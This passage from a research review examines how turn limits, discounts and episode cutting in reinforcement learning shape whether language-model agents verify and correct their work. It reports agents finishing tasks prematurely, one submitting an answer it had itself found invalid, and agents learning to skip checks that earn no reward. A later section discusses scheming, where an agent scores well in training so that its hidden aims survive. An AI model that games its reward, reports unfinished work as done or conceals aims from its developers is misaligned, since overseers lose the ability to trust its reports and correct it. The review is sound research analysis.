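Ma and colleagues measured this in groups of eight attempts, all successful, collected while training with the discount. The shortest attempt received the highest average credit per turn in 92–94% of these groups. When they recalculated the credit for the same attempts with γ = 1, the figure fell to 5–16%. Picking an attempt at random would select the shortest about 12.5% of the time.

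They also trained agents with a discount only in these all-success groups. The smallest model completed as many tasks as before, but the completion rates of the two larger ones fell by over 4 points. The middle model's success on hard tasks fell from 19.4% to 15.4%. This suggests that agents can learn to rush on tasks they have already mastered, then also rush on tasks where they need the time. Agents could similarly lose the habit of checking if they mostly practise on tasks that they pass without any checks.

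The pressure to finish early is weaker if the agent can't tell whether it has satisfied the tests. If it doesn't know what the tests cover, they might check order totals, so investigating the failure may raise its expected score. Hidden tests therefore give the agent a reason to keep looking after the visible ones pass, though it may not act on that reason.

### Agents that close the task too soon

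*Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (Li, Li et al., 2026) tested 17 models on 46 long command-line tasks, such as repairing a data pipeline or speeding up a database. Most runs had a 90-minute limit. A grader scored each part of a task and combined the scores into a reward from 0 to 1, with 0.95 counting as a pass. Visible tests covered simple cases and carried little weight. Most of the reward came from hidden tests with harder inputs, so a careful agent had to look for faults it had no sign of.

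Only 50 of the 782 runs (17 models on 46 tasks) passed, or 6.4%. Li and colleagues classified 660 of the failed runs, of which 518 ran out of time and 124 ended because the agent stopped by itself. Although this leaves 72 failures unclassified, running out of time was clearly the more common failure. An agent that is running out of time may be right to skip a check, because it needs those minutes for unfinished work.

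Li and colleagues define a false finish as an early exit at a fairly high reward, and found 14 with a reward of at least 0.75. Kimi K2.7 Code stopped work on the database task at 0.92. These agents mistakenly believed that the task was complete and had time left to test that belief. Seven of the 14 seem to come from one task, a set of legal matters that seven different models abandoned with rewards between 0.80 and 0.87 and about 20 minutes left. False finishes may therefore depend heavily on the task, and 14 cases are too few to say how common they are in general.

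The models had made different amounts of progress when they stopped early, with average rewards of 0.51 for Kimi K2.7 Code, 0.42 for MiniMax M3 and only 0.11 for Kimi K2.6. Li and colleagues attribute this to differences in judgement about when to stop, but it also reflects ability. A weaker model that gets stuck early will have a low reward whenever it stops, so stopping may be sensible.

*UltraHorizon* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared agents that had to use a set number of steps with agents that could submit at any time. The agents explored three artificial worlds with hidden rules and then submitted one description of those rules. In one world, which transforms sequences of letters, five models averaged between 54 and 99 tool calls when the number of steps was fixed. When they could choose when to submit, they averaged between 18 and 25, and the score of one of them, Qwen3-235B,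 fell by 6.44 points.

Stopping early didn't always hurt. In a world about the genetics of alien organisms, DeepSeek-V3 cut its tool calls from 71 to 12 and scored slightly higher. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained about 4 points in two of the worlds when it could choose how many steps to take. It made fewer tool calls in both, so extra steps can't be the main explanation for the gain, though Luo and colleagues suggest that the fixed number had been too small for it.

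Other agents submitted too late. In another experiment, GLM-4.5 did best in the genetics world with 25 steps and worse with more, apparently because it couldn't process so much accumulated information. These models all date from 2025 or earlier, and newer agents may time their submissions better.

Neither benchmark deducted anything for time used before the limit, so agents gained nothing by stopping early. The early exits must have come from tendencies the agents already had, possibly a habit learned under time costs in training or simple overconfidence. Neither study compared agents trained with and without such costs, so the results show that agents end tasks too soon but don't show why.

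### Knowing when to stop

Time costs are useful because an agent that never stops wastes money, and extra information can make its answer worse by drawing attention to irrelevant details. Liu and colleagues treat stopping as a skill a model can learn. In one of their tests, a simulated doctor questions a simulated patient, and after each answer the model decides whether to continue or hand the conversation to a separate model for diagnosis.

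The training examples come in pairs. One conversation in each pair is labelled "terminate" because the patient's latest answer raised the chance of a correct diagnosis by at least 50 percentage points. The other, labelled "continue", is the same conversation with a different final question, chosen so that the chance of a correct diagnosis stays below 30%. The two are almost equally long, so the model can't tell them apart by length and has to consider what the patient said. Each example also includes a written explanation of the decision.

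A model trained on these pairs led to more correct diagnoses than a rule that stopped every conversation after the same number of questions. Models trained on stopping decisions in the ordinary way did little better than that rule, and they became more likely to stop as the conversation grew longer, whatever the patient had said. On unfamiliar skin complaints, they did worse than the rule, while the model trained on pairs still did better than it, but by a smaller margin.

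The ordinary models had learned to treat length as a cue to stop, and time costs in reinforcement learning could plausibly teach the same shortcut. Paired training lets a developer discourage pointless questions without discouraging all long conversations. But the right moment to stop depends on what the score covers. Liu and colleagues define it by whether the diagnosis succeeds. By the same standard, the agent in the shop should stop as soon as the discount codes work, so even an agent that had learned perfectly when to stop would leave the rounding bug in place.

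### Penalising repetition instead of time

In *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents*, Dupty, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained agents on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text, and WebShop, a simulated online shop. Agents in such environments often waste steps in loops, so the researchers added a penalty for this. In one example, an agent kept repeating an impossible action and receiving the same error message until it had no steps left.

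Their method keeps a list of every distinct observation in the episode and deducts a fixed amount whenever a step returns one already on the list. An episode of *T* steps with *n* distinct observations therefore incurs *T* − *n* deductions, so even a long episode incurs none if every step returns something new. Dupty and colleagues report higher success rates than recent alternatives, with fewer invalid and repeated actions, which leaves more of each episode for gathering new information. A penalty inside the episode can therefore encourage investigation if it falls on steps that repeat earlier observations.

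The rule wrongly penalises one kind of check. Dupty and colleagues argue that matching the exact text never penalises a new observation. But when an agent reruns a test that may be flaky, each further failure is new evidence even if the text is identical. In the earlier example, a real bug became the more likely explanation only after 13 failures in a row, and an agent would have received about a dozen deductions by then. If the test's log printed the time of each run, the text would differ and the agent would receive no deductions.

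The table compares the reward lost by an agent that could earn 1 by submitting immediately but first spends six turns on something else. The length and repetition penalties are both 0.01.

| Scoring rule | Repeating a command that has already failed | Rerunning a test that fails identically | Reading six new files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discount of 0.95 per turn | 0.265 | 0.265 | 0.265 |
| Discount of 0.995 per turn | 0.030 | 0.030 | 0.030 |
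| Length penalty | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Turn limit, six or more turns to spare | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Turn limit, too few turns to spare | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Pass/fail reward alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Repetition penalty | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0 |

Discounts, length penalties and turn limits apply equally to turns spent correcting a mistake and turns that are wasted. Unlike wasted turns, a correction can make up for this, but only if it raises the agent's reward before the episode ends. The repetition penalty doesn't apply when an agent reads new code, but it does apply to a useful rerun, which it counts as a loop. A developer could exempt test reruns from that penalty and drop the discount, so that only the turn limit discourages careful checking. The agent in the shop could then investigate the failing test without losing reward if it had turns to spare, but it would still earn nothing for fixing the bug.

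## What happens when agents are trained on shorter or longer episodes

Raising the turn limit is the simplest way to give an agent time to correct its mistakes. But the agent also has to learn to use the extra turns well, and in several experiments, setting a high limit from the start of training made agents perform worse.

### Training web agents with different step limits

*Thinking vs. Doing* (Shen, Bai and colleagues, 2025) directly varied the limit on episode length. The study trained agents built on Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google, to carry out tasks on websites. At each step, the agent receives a screenshot and a text outline of the page. It can click, type, scroll, go back, start a web search, or stop and give an answer. It has a list of all its past actions but can see only the three most recent pages. The reward is 1 for a successful run and 0 for any other.

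The training rule, called filtered behaviour cloning, discards every failed run and teaches the model to imitate the successful ones. For a limit of *h* steps, training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\mathbb{1}[R=1]\sum_{t=0}^{h-1}\log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_{\le t}, \text{task})\right]$$

π is the probability the model gives to the action *a* it took at step *t*, given what it had observed so far. The term 𝟙[*R* = 1] equals 1 for a successful run and 0 for a failed one.

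This rule doesn't penalize extra steps, but the step limit affects which runs the model imitates. Suppose a task takes 6 steps by the direct route, or 14 if the agent opens the wrong page and has to go back. With a limit of 10, the 14-step run fails, so the model never learns from the recovery. With a limit of 20, the model imitates both runs, so it copies the mistake along with the recovery, and the longer run supplies more than twice as many actions to copy.

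Shen and colleagues first trained agents with limits of 5, 10 and 20 steps on WebArena, a set of self-hosted websites that includes a shop, a forum and a map. The agent trained with a limit of 5 learned quickly, but its success rate then fell as training continued, and it often stopped early in tests, where every agent could take up to 30 steps. The agent trained with a limit of 20 learned slowly. At first it favoured actions such as going back or trying random links, and it began to improve only after several rounds of training. Long limits helped on the site for managing a shop's content, where tasks require exploration, but made little difference on the forum.

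The agent may have learned to stop early because it trained under a short limit, or it may have overfit to a small set of examples. A limit of 5 produces fewer and shorter successful runs, so the agent had much less data to learn from, as Shen and colleagues point out. Their comparison can't separate the two explanations.

### A limit that rises during training

Their own method, TTI (test-time interaction), raises the step limit during training from 10 to 20 and then 30. They compared it with fixed limits of 10 and 30 in much larger training runs, using 128,000 synthetic tasks for real websites and 11,000 for WebArena. A second model judged which attempts succeeded during training, and it agreed with WebArena's own grader 88.9% of the time. The table gives success rates on WebVoyager, a benchmark of 427 tasks on real websites, and on the full WebArena benchmark of 812 tasks. All agents again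 had 30 steps in testing.

| Step limit in training | WebVoyager | WebArena |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 55.8% | 18.3% |
| 10 | 59.1% | 23.8% |
| 30 | 45.2% | 19.0% |
| Rising from 10 to 30 (TTI) | 64.8% | 26.1% |

On WebVoyager, the agent did worse after training with a fixed limit of 30 steps than before training. With 427 tasks, the difference between two of these success rates has a standard error of about 3 points. TTI's 19.6-point lead over the limit of 30 is therefore clear, but its 5.7-point lead over the limit of 10 is less certain. On WebArena, its lead over the limit of 10 is only 2.3 points.

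The agents' behaviour during training differed more clearly. With a limit of 10, runs became steadily shorter, and the agent backtracked or started a new search less and less often. With a limit of 30, runs quickly became much longer as the agent began to explore aimlessly. Under TTI, runs first became shorter and then lengthened once the limit reached 30, and the agent's backtracking, searching and success rate rose together.

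Backtracking declined at a limit of 10 steps even though steps carried no penalty. The training rule would produce this decline if runs with detours often exceeded the limit. However, backtracking and searching are only rough signs of belief correction, since a lost agent does both. The agent trained with a limit of 30 took many more steps and succeeded less often.

TTI didn't help on every site. On Allrecipes, the agent succeeded on 57.1% of tasks after TTI, compared with 25.7% both before training and after training with a limit of 10. On Amazon, it succeeded on only 48.3% after TTI, compared with 74.1% with the limit of 10, and the gap on GitHub was similar. Each site has only about 33 tasks, so one task changes the success rate by about 3 points, but these gaps are much larger. Shen and colleagues found that the TTI agent sometimes left sites like Amazon and GitHub to search elsewhere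 instead of using their built-in filters, and then picked up distracting information.

### Letting go of a remembered page

One Allrecipes task is to find an American apple pie recipe with at least four stars and more than 50 reviews, and to report the highest temperature in its directions. Early in TTI's training, when the limit was short, the agent kept retrying the first recipe it found. It wrote, "I remember seeing one with 613 ratings earlier", and did not look for another. After training with the longer limit, the agent opened a recipe and met a pop-up that it couldn't close. It tried a second recipe, which gave no baking temperature, then returned to the list and found one that met every condition.

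The early agent acted on the belief that the remembered recipe would lead to the answer. To give up that belief, it had to use steps to return to the list, which would help only if it had enough steps left to open and read another recipe. A short step limit makes that less likely. This is a single example that the researchers chose, but it fits the rise in backtracking they measured.

The agent trained with the longer limit still didn't act on every error it noticed. In another task, it had to find a GitHub project about AI and agriculture that was created in 2022. It wrote that the project it had found dated from 2021 and so didn't meet the criteria, then submitted it anyway. The agent had to correct this error to succeed in the episode, so scoring that ended too early can't explain the failure.

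### Asking the agent to check again

Shen and colleagues also tested whether an untrained agent would benefit from a prompt to check its work. Whenever the agent declared a task complete, they asked it to look at the page again and either confirm its answer or continue. On 62 WebArena tasks, the agent changed its action about a quarter of the time, and average success over three runs rose from 23.8% to 26.1%. In one successful change, the agent realised that it had only displayed an address it was supposed to edit.

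One re-check raised success by fewer than two tasks out of 62. With further re-checks, success reached at least 28%, but too many confused the agent, and it changed some right answers to wrong ones. Success on the map tasks fell. The extra steps did no harm unless the agent reached the limit, so false corrections probably outweighed real ones on those tasks.

Making the agent think longer before each step helped less than having it take further actions. The agent changed its action only 15% of the time, and success rose to 24.8%. Looking at the page again can give the agent new evidence, whereas further thought only reworks what it already knows.

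Shen and colleagues then added re-checks to agents at different stages of TTI training. The re-checks helped most early in training, when agents were more likely to stop too soon, and helped less later. Shen and colleagues suggest that training had already taught the later agents to do some of this checking. Both re-checks and training appear to make agents less likely to stop too soon, at least on tasks where a better answer raises the score immediately.

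### Why long episodes are harder to learn from

Longer episodes make credit assignment noisier. Filtered behaviour cloning reinforces every action in a successful run equally, whether or not it helped. In a simple model where each step adds equal, independent noise, the variance of the training update grows in proportion to run length. It would then take six times as many 30-step runs as 5-step runs to learn the value of a single action equally precisely.

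Long episodes cause the most trouble at the start of training, when a weak agent wastes most of its extra steps. *AgentGym-RL* (2025) reports that starting with many turns often led to redundant reasoning, unproductive actions and eventually a collapse in training. It therefore starts with a low limit on turns and raises it in stages. *Long-MDR* (2026) does the same with agents that research questions using text and images. When the limit was high from the start, runs often ended in a long series of poor actions after the agent had gone off track. *Long-MDR* raises the limit later, when the agent can use the extra turns to verify findings and revise its hypotheses.

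The best limit depends on the task. In *Elastic Horizon*, Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026) tried a range of fixed limits on AppWorld and on BFCL, a benchmark of tool use. As the limit rose, success increased at first and then levelled off, while the computing power used for training kept increasing. Unlike in the WebVoyager experiment, a high limit didn't clearly reduce success.

Zhang and colleagues therefore adjust the limit automatically. They find the length that 90% of recent successful runs stay within, add a fixed allowance, and move the limit part of the way towards the result. For example, if that length is 18 turns and the allowance is 5, the limit moves towards 23. This cut token use in AppWorld runs by up to 25%.

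In the shop, this method could remove the turns an agent needs to fix the rounding bug. Most successful runs would skip the repair because it adds nothing to the score, and these shorter runs would lower the limit. Any run that included the repair might then hit the limit and score 0. The method bases the limit on the turns needed to score well, which may be too few for the work the shop needs.

A short turn limit in testing can also hide what an agent learned from longer runs. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) compared trained agents with their base models under different turn limits, giving each model eight attempts per task. The trained agents' advantage shrank as the limit tightened, and under tight limits the base model did better on some tasks. This happened even where many of the failed tasks could have been solved within the limit.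 The paper suggests that training mainly improves how agents handle long tasks, without making every step better.

### Cutting training runs when the agent is stuck

A trainer could end each run when the agent stops learning anything from it, instead of setting the same limit for every run. *Reducing Belief Deviation in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM Agents* (Zou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called T3 that does this. The agents in the paper solve puzzles by asking questions, for example to discover a hidden number or a user's taste in films.

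Zou and colleagues treat the agent's belief *b* as a set of probabilities over the possible answers. If *s*\* is the true answer, they measure how far the agent is from it by

$$\Psi(b) = -\log b(s^*)$$

This is 0 when the agent is certain of the truth and grows as the truth seems less likely to it. A belief trap region is a set of beliefs that the agent never leaves once it has entered, and in which its next step is not expected to bring it closer to the truth:

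$$\mathbb{E}[\Psi(b_{t+1}) \mid b_t = b] \ge \Psi(b)$$

They attribute such traps to agents updating their beliefs less accurately the further those beliefs are from the truth. An agent that has misread one answer may interpret the next answers in light of that mistake and ask questions that yield no new information. Once its beliefs are far enough from the truth, the errors in its updates outweigh the information it collects.

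The useless steps at the end of such a run can also take credit away from good steps at the beginning. PPO, one of the algorithms that Zou and colleagues used, keeps an estimate *V* of the reward still to come. It calculates the credit for an action from later changes in that estimate:

$$\hat{A}_t = \sum_{j}(\gamma\lambda)^j\,\delta_{t+j}, \qquad \delta_t = r_t + \gamma V_{t+1} - V_t$$

λ, a number from 0 to 1, controls how much the later changes count. Suppose γ and λ are both 1, and a good question raises the estimate from 0.3 to 0.5. The agent then misreads an answer, and the estimate falls to 0.1 by the end. If the final estimate is accurate on average, the good question gets an average credit of 0.1 − 0.3 = −0.2, so training discourages it. If the trainer cuts the run at the misreading and uses the estimate at that point in place of the rest, the question gets 0.5 − 0.3 = +0.2.

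Zou and colleagues also prove that, under one condition, a long tail always makes the credit negative. That condition can't be met in their setting, because it requires the estimate to fall by more than 1 in total, and they assume it always lies between 0 and 1. The credit can still become negative, as the example above shows. Their measurements support the general mechanism. In failed runs, early actions received less credit when the turn limit was higher, and more when the runs were cut short.

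Since nobody can observe an agent's exact beliefs, each puzzle needs a practical rule for when to cut. In one game, the cut comes after five questions in a row receive the answer "unknown". In another, where the agent must identify hidden logic circuits, it comes after three tests in a row that rule out no candidate. The table shows success rates for a 7-billion-parameter model with ordinary training and with cutting, under PPO, GRPO and GSPO, a variant of GRPO.

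| Task | PPO | GRPO | GSPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a hidden number | 91.6% → 94.0% | 61.3% → 91.4% | 96.1% → 99.7% |
| Identify hidden circuits | 61.7% → 77.8% | 79.3% → 81.3% | 77.7% → 81.0% |
| Estimate film preferences | 42.0% → 49.0% | 51.7% → 52.3% | 59.0% → 62.0% |
| Recommend a film | 24.3% → 38.0% | 12.0% → 32.7% | 14.7% → 55.7% |

Before training, the model recommended the right film 27.7% of the time. Ordinary training made it worse with all three algorithms, much as training with a 30-step limit did for the web agent, while cutting episodes short raised it above its starting point. In the two film tasks, the rule for when to cut used the true preferences, which a trainer wouldn't normally have. In the preference task, a rule that cut the episode when the agent's estimate stopped changing gave 44.3% to 50.7%, depending on its threshold, so the method doesn't seem to rely on knowing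 the true preferences.

Part of the benefit comes from shorter runs alone. On the circuit task, ending runs at random with a 10% chance at each step raised PPO's success rate from 61.7% to 69.0%, nearly half the gain from the deliberate rule. But a 20% chance lowered it to 57.5%, and a 50% chance to 13.2%. Ending runs at random can therefore help if the chance is low, but a higher chance removes steps that the agent needs.

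### Whether cutting removes examples of recovery

Cutting an episode short also removes any recovery the agent would have made later. In the theory, no recovery is lost, because an agent by definition can't leave a belief trap. But the practical rules for when to cut can't guarantee that the agent is trapped. An agent that has asked five useless questions may still ask a good sixth one, and if the run has already ended, training never rewards that recovery.

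The strictest rule, used for the number puzzle, ends a run at the first guess that contradicts earlier feedback, so the agent can never correct such a guess during training. Agents trained this way may therefore get better at avoiding mistakes but have less practice at correcting them. This is an inference, since Zou and colleagues didn't test whether cutting runs short affects recovery.

In the paper's closest experiment, some successful runs were cut at the third of ten turns. The more runs were cut, the less credit the early actions received. This confirms that a mistaken cut can penalise good questions, but the experiment was based on the assumption that successful runs never entered a trap, so it doesn't cover runs in which the agent got stuck and then recovered. A direct test would give the same mistaken belief to agents trained with and without cutting, then count how many in each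 group corrected it.

The higher success rates suggest that, in these puzzles, any loss of practice at recovering from errors mattered less than the better credit assignment. The loss could matter more in long software projects, where an agent may inherit errors from an earlier session, as in the shop, and have to recover from them. A puzzle agent starts fresh and can avoid most errors by reasoning carefully. A rising limit like TTI's is less risky because the agent eventually trains on long runs in which it can get stuck and recover.

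### Planning with an inaccurate model

Short horizons have another advantage that doesn't depend on noisy rewards. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, studied an agent that first estimates from data how its actions change the world, then plans with that estimate. They distinguish the discount factor γ used for planning from the discount factor γ<sub>eval</sub> that defines how good the resulting policy really is. With high probability (at least 1 − δ), the loss from planning with the estimate is at most

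$$\frac{\gamma_{\text{eval}}-\gamma}{(1-\gamma_{\text{eval}})(1-\gamma)}R_{\max} + \frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\log\frac{2|S||A||\Pi_\gamma|}{\delta}}$$

*R*<sub>max</sub> is the largest possible reward for one step, *n* is the number of times the agent has observed each action in each state, and |*S*| and |*A*| are the numbers of states and actions. |Π<sub>γ</sub>| is the number of policies that could be best for some version of the world at discount γ. The part before the plus sign is the loss from giving too little weight to later rewards, and is zero when γ equals γ<sub>eval</sub>. The rest is the loss from errors in the estimated world. This loss shrinks as the agent collects more data, but grows with γ because small errors compound over a long plan and a larger set of policies makes overfitting easier.

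If γ<sub>eval</sub> is 0.99, lowering γ from 0.99 to 0.9 raises the loss from neglected rewards from 0 to 90 *R*<sub>max</sub>, but it reduces the factor 2/(1 − γ)² from 20,000 to 200. The total reward can't exceed 100 *R*<sub>max</sub>, so the formula is too loose for a developer to use in choosing γ. Jiang and colleagues therefore also ran simulations in small random worlds with 10 states and two actions. The loss was lowest at an intermediate γ, and the best γ rose as the agent received more data.

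An agent has to make predictions of this kind to judge whether a correction with late benefits is worthwhile. In the shop, the value of fixing the order totals depends on whether somebody will build refunds on them and whether anyone would find the bug sooner. An agent that predicts these things badly could waste a lot of time on errors that nobody would encounter. Giving less weight to distant benefits limits that waste, but the agent will also miss some worthwhile corrections.

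Lefebvre and Durand (2025), in *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability*, found that shorter planning horizons may help especially when an agent can't observe the full state of the world, as is the case for web and coding agents. Shen and colleagues recommend allowing such agents more steps because they have to gather information. These recommendations are compatible, since an agent can take many steps to gather information while giving little weight to consequences far beyond the task.

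The results on planning apply only loosely to language-model agents, which usually learn from rewards without building an explicit model of the world. They also don't justify a short evaluation, because Jiang and colleagues use a smaller γ to find a policy but still judge it by the full γ<sub>eval</sub>. A developer who trains with a short horizon for the same reason should still test whether the agent's work holds up over the longer period.

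### Corrections that pay only after the episode

Shen and colleagues measured only benefits that occur within the episode. The agent gives an answer or changes a website, a grader judges the result, and the next task begins separately. Finding a better recipe raises the score for that task. In the formula's terms, the corrected belief always has at least one use left in the scored window, so TTI's results can't show whether longer limits encourage corrections that have no use left in that window.

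Suppose the discount codes take 40 turns and repairing the rounding bug takes another 15. With a limit of 50 turns, a run that includes the repair runs out of turns, so filtered behaviour cloning discards it. With a limit of 60, the run succeeds and the model is trained to imitate it. But the model is trained equally to imitate successful runs without the repair, so the higher limit stops training from discouraging the repair without encouraging it.

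An agent that learned to backtrack in web tasks might also go back to fix errors that affect only later work. Shen and colleagues had no tasks that could test this, and their agent didn't always correct an error even when its own score depended on it, as when it submitted the 2021 project. Training would favour the repair in the shop only if the reward included the refund work, in the same episode or in a later one linked to it.

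## Whether training on short episodes makes an agent short-sighted

A developer who trains an agent in short episodes might expect it to ignore whatever happens after an episode ends. The argument for this has three steps:

1. Training gives the agent no signal about effects after the scored window.
2. Training therefore doesn't punish the agent for neglecting those effects.
3. The trained agent therefore neglects them.

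The third step doesn't follow, because such training penalizes neither neglect nor care. Suppose the agent in the shop can give a new function a clear name or a confusing one, and both take the same number of tokens. The clear name helps only later sessions, so the choice doesn't affect the reward, and training gives the agent no reason to change the naming habit it started with. A language model that learned from well-written code will probably keep choosing clear names.

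Correcting a belief is different because it takes time inside the window. If that time lowers the reward, training does act on the choice. Suppose the agent makes a check with probability π, and a single parameter θ sets that probability through π = 1/(1 + e<sup>−θ</sup>). With *N* uses of the belief left in the window, a check changes the score by *Ng* − *c* on average. Policy-gradient training then moves θ on average in proportion to

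$$\frac{d}{d\theta}\,\pi\,(Ng - c) = \pi(1-\pi)(Ng - c)$$

With no uses left and *c* = 0.1, the last bracket is −0.1, so training makes checks rarer. If *c* is also zero, the bracket is zero and training has no systematic effect on how often the agent checks. The third step therefore holds for corrections only where checking lowers the reward, as it does under a discount, a length penalty or a tight turn limit. Under a pass/fail reward with turns to spare, checking doesn't lower the reward, so the agent may keep its existing habit of checking.

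The factor π(1 − π) weakens the pressure as checks become rare. At π = 0.01, the pressure is about 4% as strong as at π = 0.5. The same factor slows any recovery if the developer later starts to reward checks, because an agent that checks once in a hundred attempts gives training few examples to reinforce.

### A mixed set of tasks

Training sets contain many kinds of task, and an agent may learn one habit for all of them. Suppose that five uses of a belief remain in the window in a share *x* of the tasks, and none remain in the rest. An agent that always makes the careful check from the earlier example, with *c* = 0.1 and *g* = 0.047, changes its average score by

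$$5gx - c = 0.235x - 0.1$$

This is positive only when *x* exceeds about 43%. If 30% of tasks have later uses, the habit loses about 0.03 per task, and if 60% do, it gains about 0.04. With ten later uses instead of five, the threshold falls to about 21%. With only two, no share is high enough, because the check has no net benefit even in tasks that have later uses.

The quick check, which subtracts 0.02 from the score and adds 0.016 per use, raises the average score once *x* exceeds 25%. It scores higher than the careful check until *x* reaches about 52%. Between those two values, training encourages the agent to check, but less carefully than it should.

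An agent that can tell how much of the episode is left can check when there are later uses and skip the check when there are none. The table compares three agents and assumes that ten more uses follow the window in every task.

| Agent | Scored value, *x* = 30% | Full value, *x* = 30% | Scored value, *x* = 60% | Full value, *x* = 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never checks | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always checks | −0.030 | +0.441 | +0.041 | +0.511 |
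| Checks only if uses remain in the window | +0.041 | +0.182 | +0.081 | +0.363 |

The selective agent scores highest in both cases because it saves 0.1 on every task where a check can't raise its score. But the agent that always checks is worth more to the people who rely on the work. When only 30% of tasks have later uses in the window, the selective agent loses more than half of the full value.

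Mixing tasks therefore protects the habit of checking only while the agent can't tell them apart, and agents often can. The one-legged robot that received the remaining time as an input waited until just before the time limit to throw itself forward. A coding agent that decides when to submit can tell when the episode is about to end, even if the developer hides the turn counter or varies the limit. In the shop example, the discount codes already work when the agent sees the failed test, so this is when it has the best reason to expect that a check won't raise its score.

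### Myopic training and myopic policies

Training is myopic if it never rewards an action for effects beyond a set point in time, and a policy is myopic if the trained agent gives no weight to effects beyond some point. Myopic training doesn't guarantee a myopic policy, because several different aims can earn the same reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites the example of an agent that earned reward for collecting a coin. The coin always lay at the right end of the level, and the agent learned to run right instead of seeking the coin. Similarly, an agent that cares only about today's tests and one that cares about the shop's future earn the same reward whenever the two aims don't conflict.

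*Scheming AIs* describes two ways an agent could come to care about effects after the incentivized episode. The aim may arise on its own, before it affects the agent's performance in training, or it may arise because it motivates the agent to seek high reward. For instance, an agent that wants to achieve something later has a reason to score well now, so that training doesn't change that aim.

Carlsmith argues that training gives no direct pressure towards either kind of aim. Training also penalizes such an aim whenever it leads the agent to give up reward within the episode, unless the agent is deliberately seeking reward. If repairing the rounding bug lowers the score, an agent that repaired it out of care for the shop would lose reward. Choosing clear names wouldn't reduce its reward, so training could remove the habit of repairing bugs but leave the habit of naming functions well.

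A developer can also try to train an agent to have long-term aims using short episodes. Carlsmith points out that companies already do something similar when they train models to be harmless. The training may use single conversations, but the company wants the model to refuse to help build a bomb even if the bomb won't go off for ten years. The people or models that judge each answer take its later effects into account, and the model is rewarded immediately based on their judgement. This doesn't settle whether the model comes to care about those effects or only about the judgement.

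The essay *Open Problems with Myopia* describes a test with a button. An agent that presses it gains 1 point in this episode and loses 10 in the next. A short-sighted agent should press it. But suppose each episode's agent reasons in the same way and knows this. If it decides to press, its predecessor probably pressed too, so it expects 1 − 10 = −9, compared with 0 if it decides not to press. An agent that cares only about its own episode could then leave the button alone. *Open Problems with Myopia* treats this kind of reasoning as a reason myopia may fail to rule out unwanted behaviour.

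In another version, pressing the button takes 10 points from every agent after step 1,000, and the agent doesn't know which step it is in. If it thinks there is more than a 10% chance that it is past step 1,000, it does better by not pressing. The mixed set of tasks has the same structure. If an agent can't tell whether five uses or none remain, but thinks the chance of five is above 43%, it should check.

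Leaving the button alone resembles a correction, since it gives up a little now for a larger benefit in the next episode. The essay argues for an agent that presses, because one that sacrifices present reward for later reward might also behave well in training so that it can pursue different aims afterwards. With the rounding bug, the shop's owner wants an agent that does make the sacrifice. Much of the disagreement about short episodes comes from this difference. Being willing to give up reward now is useful when the agent wants the shop to work, but dangerous when it wants something its developers would reject.

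### Selection between agents

Even if each agent learns only from immediate reward, a developer may choose between agents based on longer-term results. Krueger and colleagues tested this in their game, where defecting increases the current reward but reduces the next one by more. Always defecting yields a reward of −0.5 per step and always cooperating yields 0, but training with a discount factor of 0 still pushes each agent to defect.

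They then added population-based training, which trains several agents in parallel and regularly replaces the worst-scoring 20% with copies of agents from the top 20%. Agents from large populations often cooperated, but agents trained alone with the same policy-gradient method almost never did. Selection compares whole agents, so an agent that happens to cooperate benefits from its own earlier cooperation and survives. Cooperation was more likely when selection was more frequent and when populations were larger, since larger populations more often contained an unusually cooperative agent.

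Selection can favour cooperation in two ways. When selection is based on reward over several steps, the later benefit of cooperating counts. Krueger and colleagues also saw cooperation when selection followed every step, because an agent that is cooperating now was probably cooperating a step ago, so its present reward tends to be higher. To separate the two explanations, they replaced the population with an outer policy-gradient method that summed rewards over an interval. That method produced cooperation only when the interval was longer than one step.

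Moving the agents between copies of the environment, so that the benefit of an agent's cooperation went to whichever agent replaced it in that copy, largely removed the effect. In most settings cooperation returned almost to its usual level, though it still reached 20% with ten agents and selection after every step.

The same technique failed in a simulated news service, where a recommender could raise its accuracy either by predicting clicks better or by changing which users it had. Population-based training made the recommenders more accurate, but they also changed users' interests more. Above 60% accuracy, recommenders trained this way caused larger shifts than equally accurate ones trained without it.

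A developer of coding agents might make a similar selection by training several versions and keeping the one whose projects turn out best. If the shop tried each version for a month, a version that repaired the rounding bug would do better on refunds, even if refunds had never counted in its training. This selection is probably much weaker than the selection in the experiment. Choosing one of eight versions once conveys at most three bits of information, and it can't favour a habit that none of the eight has. It also works only if each version keeps its own project. If all eight work in one repository, a repair by one helps its competitors equally, much as in the experiment where agents changed places.

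### Exploring with no reward for later episodes

Rentschler and Roberts (2025), in *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, tested whether agents would gather information without any bonus for doing so. They had Llama 3.2 3B, a small language model, play a game with three slot machines that each paid out with a fixed but unknown probability. After each episode, the payout probabilities had a 1-in-30 chance of changing, so what the agent learned usually stayed useful. The model could see its recent actions and rewards in its 1,024-token context.

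The model was trained with DQN, a form of Q-learning in which a neural network estimates the reward that will follow each action. The training data came from random play. Rewards within an episode and rewards from later episodes had separate discount factors. On a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is play with full knowledge of the machines, the model scored 0.70 with a cross-episode discount factor of 0.9. Thompson sampling, a standard exploration method, scored 0.61.

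The model scored no better than random play, within the margin of error, when it couldn't use information from earlier episodes. This happened with a context of 32 tokens, which was too short to hold that information, and with new machines after every episode, which made the information useless.

Rentschler and Roberts report that the model kept exploring even with a cross-episode discount of 0, with no appreciable loss of performance. That setting should also have removed the reason to explore, since no action then earned credit for later episodes. The model's choices were varied at first and became more predictable as it gained experience. Rentschler and Roberts give no score for this run, only a plot of how random the choices were, so it's hard to judge how well the agent did.

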